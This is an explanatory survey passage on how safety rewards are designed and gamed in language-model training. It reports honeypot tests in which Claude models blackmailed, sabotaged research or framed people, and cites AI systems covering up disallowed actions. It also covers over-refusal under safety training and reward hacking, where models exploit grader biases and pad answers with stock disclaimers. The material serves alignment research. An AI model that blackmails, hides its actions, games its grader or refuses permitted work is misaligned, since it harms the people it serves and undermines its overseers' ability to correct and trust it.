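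*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, rather than to rewards that accidentally encouraged it or to side effects of training for other abilities. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness environments (training tasks together with the means of scoring responses) were chats in which the model had no tools. When given company emails and the tools to act on them, the model relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about rogue AI. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the safety training may have been partly tied to the Claude character.

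The researchers then changed the environments without changing what the user asked. Most of the original prompts contained a harmful request or a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. The new versions added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these system prompts tried to describe circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. The model was still chatting with a person, and the tools were of no use for the request.

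A version of Claude Sonnet 4 trained on a mix of old and new environments improved faster on the honeypots than one trained on the old environments alone. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect "small but significant" when they describe the experiment, though their introduction says the change "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment. They show the difference as training curves without giving a number for its size, so the more modest description is safer. Even a small effect is notable, because the added tools were unrelated to the temptation in the honeypots.

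### What Anthropic discloses about scoring

Anthropic has not published a reward formula for these environments. Kutasov and colleagues mention a preference model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback. Neither source explains how Anthropic combines the two kinds of feedback or whether a grader reads the constitution when scoring an answer.

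The preference model had the same weakness as Claude. When the researchers fine-tuned on selected good responses to honeypot-like scenarios, selecting them by the preference model's scores gave worse results than using a prompted language model as the judge. The researchers think the preference model was poorly calibrated on proper behaviour in such situations. Its scores were learned mostly from chats, so they may not be reliable for judging what an agent should do with someone else's email.

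The constitution's documented role comes mainly before reinforcement learning. In 2022, Anthropic's feedback model had used short principles to choose between two answers. The methods of 2026 put a much longer constitution into the training text in three ways:

- **Documents.** Claude writes articles, podcast transcripts and other texts that discuss the constitution, and the model trains on them as it would on web pages.
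- **Stories.** The model also trains on fiction in which an AI behaves as the constitution describes and the narration gives its reasons.
- **Rewritten answers.** Claude revises example answers with the relevant section of the constitution in view, and the model learns to imitate the revised versions.

Training on documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In tests on a small model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness environments. Anthropic had shown that its constitution could shape a model before reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues list "finding a way to ensure rewards are consistent with the constitution" among the problems still to solve.

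### Good answers to the wrong test

Most of the numbers in *Teaching Claude Why* come from supervised fine-tuning, which is quicker to repeat. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

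| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, filtered to keep responses that resist the temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
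| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly weak, given that every example showed the model resisting a temptation much like those in the test. To get the better responses in the third row, the researchers used context distillation, as OpenAI had for its o-series models. They put instructions to be transparent and respect rules in the system prompt, then removed them before training.

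The advice data worked with far less text. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval more often. Claude discusses the risks and ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in a wider automated audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The same problem appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, and it scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 on honeypots, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

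### How far good conduct carries over

By December 2026 Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. But that month Lindsey (2026) wrote for the company's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey added that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

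This result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 44 out of 53, because the training data and the tests both differ. Claude 4's harmlessness environments consisted mostly of harmful requests, which mainly teach a model when to decline. In the data that generalised best at both companies, a user has a reasonable aim but is under pressure to cut a corner, and a good answer helps with the aim without cutting the corner. These were also conversations, yet OpenAI's model became less deceptive when using tools and Anthropic's stopped nearly all its blackmail. The chat format was therefore probably a smaller obstacle to generalisation than the narrow range of decisions Claude 4 had practised.

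Nobody has tested this explanation directly by training on both kinds of conversation with the same grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and such measurements could help test the explanation.

It also matters which model writes the example answers. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning and was prone to blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. For certain small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the blackmail, while deleting the prompts did not. Anthropic's weak result with filtered honeypots fits this pattern, because a filter removes visible misconduct but the remaining answers still come from a model with the unwanted tendency. Reinforcement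 learning with a rubric might avoid part of the problem by rewarding better conduct than the starting model usually shows, provided the policy sometimes produces it.

OpenAI tested whether a model did better than a baseline, but a model can do that and still behave badly. In one analysis, deception with tools fell from 91.3% to 67.8% of cases. That is a large improvement, but nobody should deploy an agent that deceives people two times in three. A better average also doesn't rule out serious incidents like Lindsey's examples.

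Realistic prompts also produced smaller gains. Sixteen of OpenAI's 53 evaluations used data from real use of its products. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, so the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. The 3.6-point gain is the better guide to what users would notice.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that many alignment tests measure a few shared tendencies, which would explain why training on one kind of conduct improves others. Their evidence is mixed. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.107. That is higher than chance would produce, but low enough that a model could be honest about medicine and careless with a company's files.

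Transfer is easier to show within one kind of failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each method targeted a known failure that a benchmark could measure. When Claude 4's developers built its harmlessness environments, blackmail was not a known failure and they had no benchmark for it.

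## Safety rewards compared on open reasoning models and agents

Since 2025, university groups have used open models with a few billion parameters to compare rubrics, safety classifiers, preference models and simple rules as sources of reward. These models are cheap to train, so the groups can change one thing at a time. A company that changes its safety reward usually changes the model, the data and the safeguards too, as OpenAI did between o3 and GPT-5.

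### Scoring what an agent does

An agent, a model that can call tools, may cause harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by deleting the wrong files. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores everything from the agent's first tool call to its final reply. Its reward has four dimensions, whose weights depend on the kind of task. One kind, the "sensitive" task, is a legitimate request where a mistake could do damage.

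| Dimension | What the criteria check | Weight, harmful task | Weight, sensitive task | Weight, benign task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | Which tools the agent calls, how often and in what order | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Argument safety | Inputs to the tools, such as passwords or a payment above a limit | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | The final reply to the user | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
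| Helpfulness | Completion of a permitted task | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

GPT-5.1 wrote 2,353 training tasks (2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign) and a rubric for each. It built the criteria from templates, such as one requiring the agent to call a certain tool before another. The researchers discarded any rubric that mentioned a nonexistent tool parameter.

If pᵢ is the weighted share of criteria that the agent meets in dimension i, the dimension's score and the total reward are

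rᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1  and  R = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

In RUBAS, the score for each dimension and the overall reward both run from −1 to 1. Some criteria are strict, and breaking one gives the whole dimension a penalty score. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear unnecessary files, a sensitive task, and the agent deletes some before listing what is in the folder. If that breaks one of three equally weighted tool-use criteria and the agent meets all the others, the reward is 0.80. If the criterion is strict and the penalty is −1, the reward drops to 0.41. RUBAS thus avoids a problem with Sparrow, which averaged over 23 rules, so a single violation barely lowered the reward.

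Programs check every criterion except refusal. A tool call is structured data, so a program can check, for example, whether the agent called the delete function on a given folder. The same approach would work if someone asked an agent to unlock a stranger's car through a rental company's system. It would not work for the car-theft question, where RUBAS could only search the reply for forbidden patterns and would probably miss operational steps worded in unexpected ways. Keyword searches are unreliable for detecting refusals, so the reward uses the refusal label from Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's safety classifier.

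Two other rules cover the form of the output. A trajectory that runs out of tokens gets −0.5. One that reaches its final reply without any reasoning loses 0.6, because the policy might otherwise learn to skip reasoning.

### RUBAS against simpler rewards

Loye and colleagues trained three open models with RUBAS and four alternatives:

- The simple rule gives 1 on a harmful task if the agent refuses and calls no tool. On a benign task it gives 1 for calling any tool, and on a sensitive task all the tools called must also be on a safe list.
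- The guard model, again Qwen3Guard, gives 1 for a safe trajectory and −1 for an unsafe one.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model.
- SFT imitates safe trajectories that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote.

In the table, "risk" is the average rate of unsafe behaviour on four agent benchmarks, in percent. "Tool use" is the score on a test of correct tool calls.

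| Training | Qwen3-8B: risk | Qwen3-8B: tool use | Qwen3-14B: risk | Qwen3-14B: tool use | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk | GLM-4.7-Flash: tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Simple rule | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Guard model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 60.7 | 11.8 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| SFT | 39.1 | 57.6 | 38.1 | 57.0 | 36.8 | 65.0 |
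| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

On Qwen3-8B, RUBAS cut risk by more than two-thirds but lowered the tool-use score by 4.2 points. The simple rule lowered the score by 2.9 points and left noticeably more risk. On the 14-billion-parameter model, RUBAS's lead over the simple rule shrank to 1.6 points, a small gain for the work of writing 2,353 rubrics.

Four runs have a tool-use score near zero because the model collapsed into repetitive text or stopped calling tools. The researchers repeated each run with two more random seeds, and every repeat collapsed too. The two lowest risk scores in the table, 6.9 and 11.8, come from collapsed models, which can do little damage because they can't act. On GLM-4.7-Flash, only RUBAS and SFT left a working model. RUBAS's safety gain there was smaller than on the Qwen models, perhaps because GLM-4.7-Flash uses only 3 billion of its 30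 billion parameters for each token.

DPO learned from the same rubrics as RUBAS. To make the preference pairs, the researchers sampled 12 answers per task from Qwen3-8B, scored them with the RUBAS reward, and kept the best and the worst. The gap between 37.6% and 15.9% therefore suggests that scoring fresh answers throughout training works better than using a fixed set of pairs, but it does not show whether a rubric is a better standard than people's choices.

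Leaving out one dimension at a time on Qwen3-8B had mixed effects. Risk rose from 15.9% to 27.9% without response safety and to 21.6% without tool-use safety. Without argument safety, risk fell to 9.7%, but the tool-use score also dropped by 3.8 points. The argument safety dimension seems mainly to have taught the agent to use its tools correctly.

The rubrics are reasonably stable. On 200 tasks, scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those of human-revised rubrics by a weighted average of 0.115, and GPT-5.1's repeated attempts differed by about as much. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, so the automatic ones probably miss some bad behaviour.

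### Separate rewards or one preference reward

For chat models, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) introduced TARS in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, briefly trained it on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts. On harmful prompts, the reward comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that scores the answer for harm in several categories. The safety reward is 1 if the highest score, m, is below 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise. On harmless prompts, a general preference model supplies the reward. An answer in the wrong format gets 0 in either case.

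The cut-off at 0.1 was meant to leave room for exploration, but it may also help by keeping GRPO from magnifying small differences in harm score, which it might do with DeepSeek-R1's safety model. For example, if the car-theft question is in the harmful set, an overview with a harm score of 0.08 and a refusal with 0.02 both earn 1. But TARS shares a weakness with R1, because the safety classifier never scores answers to prompts in the harmless set.

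In Kim and colleagues' experiments, models trained with separate rewards showed nearly the same trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions as models trained with a single preference reward for all prompts. Separate rewards let the researchers push the models further towards safety, with a loss of helpfulness, so the advantage matters mainly to a developer who wants a very cautious model. Kim and colleagues conclude that separate rewards are more effective, but their curves support only this narrower advantage.

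The mix of prompts mattered more. When the researchers trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the answers became very short, and the model refused even harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts prevented this, and adding harmless prompts that look alarming reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

TARS resisted 94.5% of attacks from PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, when its reasoning was in the proper format, which it nearly always was. A model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning resisted 73.0%. Kim and colleagues also found that TARS preserved general abilities better than SFT or DPO did.

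Training with a single general preference model can also improve safety. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using only Skywork-Reward-V2, a general preference model, as the reward. The trained model's score on AIR-Bench, a safety test that counts refusals, rose from 0.26 to 0.66, compared with 0.59 after SFT on STAR-1's examples. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 46.3% to 49.5%. With Qwen3-8B, the AIR-Bench score rose from 0.40 to 0.58 and accuracy on contest mathematics held steady, but the score on a graduate-level science test fell by 1.2 points. None of these tests measures over-refusal, so some of the safety gain may come from the models simply refusing more often.

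### A refusal as the correct answer

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to make safety as easy to check as arithmetic. Each training prompt is labeled harmful or benign, and a program detects refusals by searching the answer for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". Refusing a harmful prompt earns a reward, and refusing a benign one brings a penalty of the same size. On benign prompts, an answer earns a bonus if a helpfulness model scores it above the group average. The policy also earns a reward for reasoning about safety in the required format. Training used PPO and needed fewer than 200 steps.

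| Model | PAIR attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts answered | Change in school mathematics | Change in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | +4.4 points | −0.1 points |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | −8.3 points | −2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% | +2.9 points | −1.6 points |

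These are strong results for a reward that needs so few resources. However, the Llama model lost 8.3 points in mathematics, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they say the method maintains or even improves general ability. The largest model also refused more harmless prompts than before.

The program checks whether the model refused, but someone still has to decide whether it should have. If the car-theft question is labeled harmful, the neutral and scolding refusals (C and D) earn full marks, while the overview (B) earns as little as the operational steps (A). If it is labeled benign, A and B are both acceptable and the more helpful one scores higher, which could easily be A. A binary label works for clearly harmful or clearly benign requests but fails on dual-use prompts, much like the fixed groups in GPT-4's training.

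### Groups in which every answer scores the same

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards, and a yes-or-no safety reward often produces such groups. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, worked out how often. If the policy answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is

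P = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

When the policy answers a prompt safely with probability p = 0.5, nearly every group of eight answers contains both safe and unsafe ones. That share falls to 57% at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.01. It is also 8% at p = 0.99, but this hardly matters because the model already behaves well there. The problem is serious for prompts that the policy almost always answers unsafely, because eight unsafe answers produce the same zero advantages as eight safe ones, so the prompts that most need correction get the least. In experiments with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, half of the groups were entirely unsafe.

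The policy can still change in such a group. Many implementations add an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in the output, and this bonus and the KL penalty still apply when the advantages are zero. Chen and colleagues show that together these two terms pull the policy towards a flattened version of the reference model. If they have equal weight, each answer's probability becomes proportional to the square root of its probability under the reference model. Two unsafe answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would move to 0.75 and 0.25. The policy then gives a wider variety of unsafe answers without becoming safer, which the researchers observed on difficult prompts.

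Ties at the top of the reward scale cause a different problem. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which the safety reward rose quickly and stayed near its maximum of 1. Over-refusal kept rising until about step 100, apparently because the policy had learned to refuse any prompt containing an alarming word. After that, the learning signal was too weak to correct the over-refusal. Plain GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation produced a model that resisted 99.9% of harmful prompts but also refused 74.3% of harmless ones. Its average score on mathematics, code and knowledge fell from 67.7 to 63.9.

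Liu and colleagues reduced false refusals mostly by changing the prompts. They identified the words that triggered refusals, had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing the same words, and rewarded helpful answers to them. They also added a measure against reliance on prompt formatting. With both changes, false refusals fell to 31.0%, and resistance to harmful prompts fell to 97.1%. Without the new prompts, false refusals rose to 70.0%.

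Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, adds safe example answers for the policy to imitate during reinforcement learning when every answer in a group is unsafe. It also drops the answers whose advantages differ least and applies the KL penalty only to benign prompts. A reward model scores safety, usefulness and honesty separately. For harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score alone. For benign prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores, so a safe but useless answer can't score well.

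| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average safety error | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 76.1 |
| Plain GRPO | 15.5% | 78.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 12.5% | 78.7 |
| ThinkSafe, SFT on safe answers | 4.5% | 78.4 |
| Beacon | 1.9% | 80.6 |

The safety error is the average of the harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks and the needless-refusal rate on a fourth. Beacon's error rate was 2.1% when judged by GPT-6 and 1.9% when judged by human annotators. Three general fixes for tied groups, developed for other kinds of training, did no better than plain GRPO.

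Beacon is best compared with ThinkSafe, which supplies its training data and example answers. Imitating those answers without reinforcement learning produces most of Beacon's improvement. But the examples can't fully explain Beacon's result, since its error was still only 4.7% without them.

Another way to break ties is to have the grader compare answers. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses this method for agents that use tools. For each task, the policy produces four trajectories, and a language model judges all six possible pairs, awarding 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Each trajectory's reward is its total, from 0 to 3. If the judge only decided whether each trajectory was appropriate, it might reject all four, whereas comparing them still shows which is least bad. However, as with other comparison-based rewards, the best of four unsafe trajectories gets a positive advantage.

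### Four graded scores

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer-grained reward. GPT-4o grades each response to a harmful prompt on whether the reasoning assesses the risk, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. By default, the reward is the plain sum of the four scores. Another language model writes guidance for each prompt in advance, such as a list of harmful details that a response might contain.

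The researchers also choose prompts by difficulty. They sample several answers to each prompt before reinforcement learning, discard prompts the model already handles well, and favour those of medium difficulty. Training on randomly chosen prompts failed to converge.

To protect reasoning, they train on mathematics, code and other checkable tasks at the same time and compare the two resulting gradients, g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If the gradients conflict, so that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

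g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

For example, if g_r is (0, 1) and g_s is (3, −1), the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). The correction keeps the safety update from opposing the reasoning update, but only to a first approximation, so small losses can still add up over many steps.

The comparison covers several earlier methods, all retrained on the same DeepSeek distillations. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

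| Training | Average safety score | Safety without the reasoning-based scores | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 49.3 | 65.5 |
| AlphaAlign | 67.8 | 84.9 | 60.0 |
| TARS | 73.0 | 86.1 | 63.5 |
| GRPO, one safety signal | 78.7 | 94.2 | 61.8 |
| PPO, one safety signal | 83.5 | 94.5 | 62.1 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 97.8 | 64.8 |

The middle column is recalculated from the published scores. Two of the eight scores in the original average depend on whether the model's reasoning identifies the risk, which one of SAVeR²'s four rewards directly trains. Without those two scores, SAVeR²'s lead over GRPO with a single safety signal falls from 14 points to less than 4. Whether a reward should cover the reasoning at all is a separate question. If only the answer matters, using four graded rewards was a modest improvement over using one.

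The safety scores also match those of a version that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts in a separate test, compared with 4.7% for the untrained model. Adding benign prompts and suitable rewards for them reduced the refusal rate to 22.3% and lowered the safety score by about three points.

Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The model's share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its score for general knowledge fell by 1.3 points. They did not train another model of that size with a simpler reward for comparison.

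### How much depends on the type of reward

Results for supposedly the same method vary widely between research groups. Three of the papers applied plain GRPO with a safety reward to the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation and tested the trained model on StrongREJECT.

| Experiment | Safe answers on StrongREJECT | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 76.0% | 6.4% |
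| Sun and colleagues | 92.0% | not given |
| Liu and colleagues | 100% | 70.0% |

The last two groups share members and report identical reasoning scores for this model, so they may well have tested the same one in different ways. Differences in prompts, reward details and testing can matter as much as the choice between a rubric and a classifier. A ranking from any one of these papers is therefore weak evidence of how the rewards would rank in another training set-up.

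The tests also tend to resemble the rewards. Zhang and colleagues first used the same phrase search that supplied AlphaAlign's reward to judge whether an attack had failed. AlphaAlign let through almost no harmful requests in their tests, but it failed on about one in seven StrongREJECT requests when Sun and colleagues tested it on different models. Most of the chat experiments use a version of Llama Guard to judge safety, so any mistake it shares with the training classifier would go unnoticed. Beacon is a welcome exception because it includes a human check.

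With those reservations, detailed rewards have fairly consistently done better than a single safe-or-unsafe verdict, though often by only a few points. The best evidence for them is the agent experiment on Qwen3-8B, because programs can check tool calls reliably and there is more for a detailed rubric to score. Coarse rewards ruined GLM-4.7-Flash, which is a practical reason to prefer detailed ones. In chat, the choice of prompts has had at least as large an effect as the reward. Training on harmless prompts with alarming words reduced over-refusal in experiments by both Kim and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, even though they used different reward designs.

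These experiments don't show that preference models are obsolete. TARS and AlphaAlign both use a learned model to score helpfulness, and the single preference model of Jia and colleagues improved safety on its own. None of these studies tested new human safety comparisons, collected under a clear policy, against a rubric written from that policy. The closest test is still OpenAI's 2024 comparison of human data with Rule-Based Rewards.

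## How models learn to satisfy the grader without behaving better

A model's score from a grader can rise because the model behaves better or because it has found something the grader overrates, and the training curve looks the same in both cases. In 2026, several research groups found ways to distinguish the two, mostly by scoring the same answers with judges that were not used in training. They tested medical, scientific and general questions rather than safety, so applying their results to safety rubrics is an inference.

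### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score for answer y to prompt x as a sum:

J(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, B is the combined effect of the grader's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises average B while average r_true stays flat or falls.

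Random errors in a grader's scores tend to cancel out over many answers, but a bias always pushes the policy in the same direction. Suppose the policy has learned to answer the car-theft question with a general overview, and four sampled overviews are equally good. One ends with "Always act within the law", which the grader overrates by 0.05, so the scores are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85. GRPO gives the answer with the stock sentence an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, entirely because of the grader's bias. Bias therefore matters most once the policy has made the easy improvements, which may be why reward hacking often appears late in a run.

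In an ordinary training run nobody can observe r_true or separate one bias from another. Wang and colleagues therefore planted a known bias in the reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 · b

b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and on medical conversations from HealthBench. In each run they planted one of four preferences: for certain words, a rigid output format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced them in those settings.

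| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and in poor answers before hacking began. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. At a ratio of 0.53, if 10% of poor answers contained self-praise, about 5.6% of good ones did. On each task, the model first exploited the features that already occurred in good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with the good content. Six runs are not many, but the pattern also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. If this explanation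 is right, a safety grader that overrates apologies would be easy to exploit, because correct refusals already contain them.

Shortcuts spread faster when the model could produce them more easily. The rigid format spread the slowest, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked outright, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three features.

Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the reward included a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. Some general benchmarks did not show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the untrained model scored 10.3. The Arena-Hard judge may have favored self-praise, as the biased reward did.

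### A cheap grader and a better one

Experiments with planted biases show how reward hacking happens, but developers also need to know how much of it ordinary graders allow. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to answers from saved versions of the policy, but its verdicts were not used in the reward.

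The researchers looked at the criteria for which the training grader had started to give credit since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. Their "exploitation rate" is a weighted share of these:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Training grader | Agreement with panel, medical | Exploitation rate, medical | Agreement with panel, science | Exploitation rate, science |
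|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the panel judged nearly two-thirds of the credit the model was newly earning to be undeserved. The model's score on HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as an outside check, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277. With the better grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini still climbed by about 25 points when training started from larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

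The rise under GPT-4o-mini is clearer evidence of hacking than the steady 15–21% under the better grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Newly credited criteria will always include some random grading errors, even if the policy has learned nothing new. GPT-OSS-120B also matched medical experts' verdicts about as well as the panel judges did (a macro-F1 of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9), so some of the disagreements may be the panel's mistakes.

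The 53,447 cases of undeserved credit across all the runs fell into three kinds of error. In 36.0% of them, the grader gave credit for an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 34.6%, the grader credited something that the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic or made a related point, but did not make the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both.

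Graders can easily make the most common of these errors when applying OpenAI's rules for replies about self-harm. A careless grader could give full credit to a reply that acknowledges the user's feelings but never encourages them to seek help. Splitting the requirement into separate yes-or-no propositions, as OpenAI did in 2024, prevents this error but not the other two.

### Rubrics that pay for more content

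A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical run with the better grader. When the three panel judges had the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

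| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the criteria mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that did so carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalised errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As the model met more of the content criteria, its answers made more false claims because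 they were longer, although the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed.

The comparison probably exaggerates the decline. The judges without rubrics had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The trained model also scored well above the original on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. But HealthBench's rubrics also give most of their weight to content, and the fall in factual correctness would matter in medicine under almost any weighting.

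### What a stock disclaimer earns

Some of the medical criteria concerned safety, such as whether an answer advised consulting a healthcare provider before acting. A model can meet such a criterion by adding the same sentence to every answer. Training raised the share of safety-disclaimer criteria the model met from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category, while the judges' rating for safety fell slightly. The fall is too small to show that the answers became more dangerous, but the added disclaimers brought no measurable gain in safety.

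The same could happen with the car-theft question. Suppose its rubric has three equally weighted criteria: the answer contains no usable sequence of steps, offers some prevention advice, and doesn't criticise the user. The operational steps (answer A) meet only the last criterion and score 0.33. If the model adds "Always lock your car", the answer scores 0.67, the same as the neutral refusal (C). If the model also writes the steps as flowing prose and the grader fails to recognise them, the answer gets full marks, as the careful overview (B) does.

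Safety rubrics differ from these medical ones because many of their criteria prohibit certain content. A policy can meet such criteria most easily by writing very little, so training on them would probably push it towards refusals rather than padding, much as the models that OpenAI trained on human safety data in 2024 over-refused. A rubric that also requires help with permitted requests discourages this, provided the grader can distinguish real help from a perfunctory sentence.

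### A refusal with an invented policy

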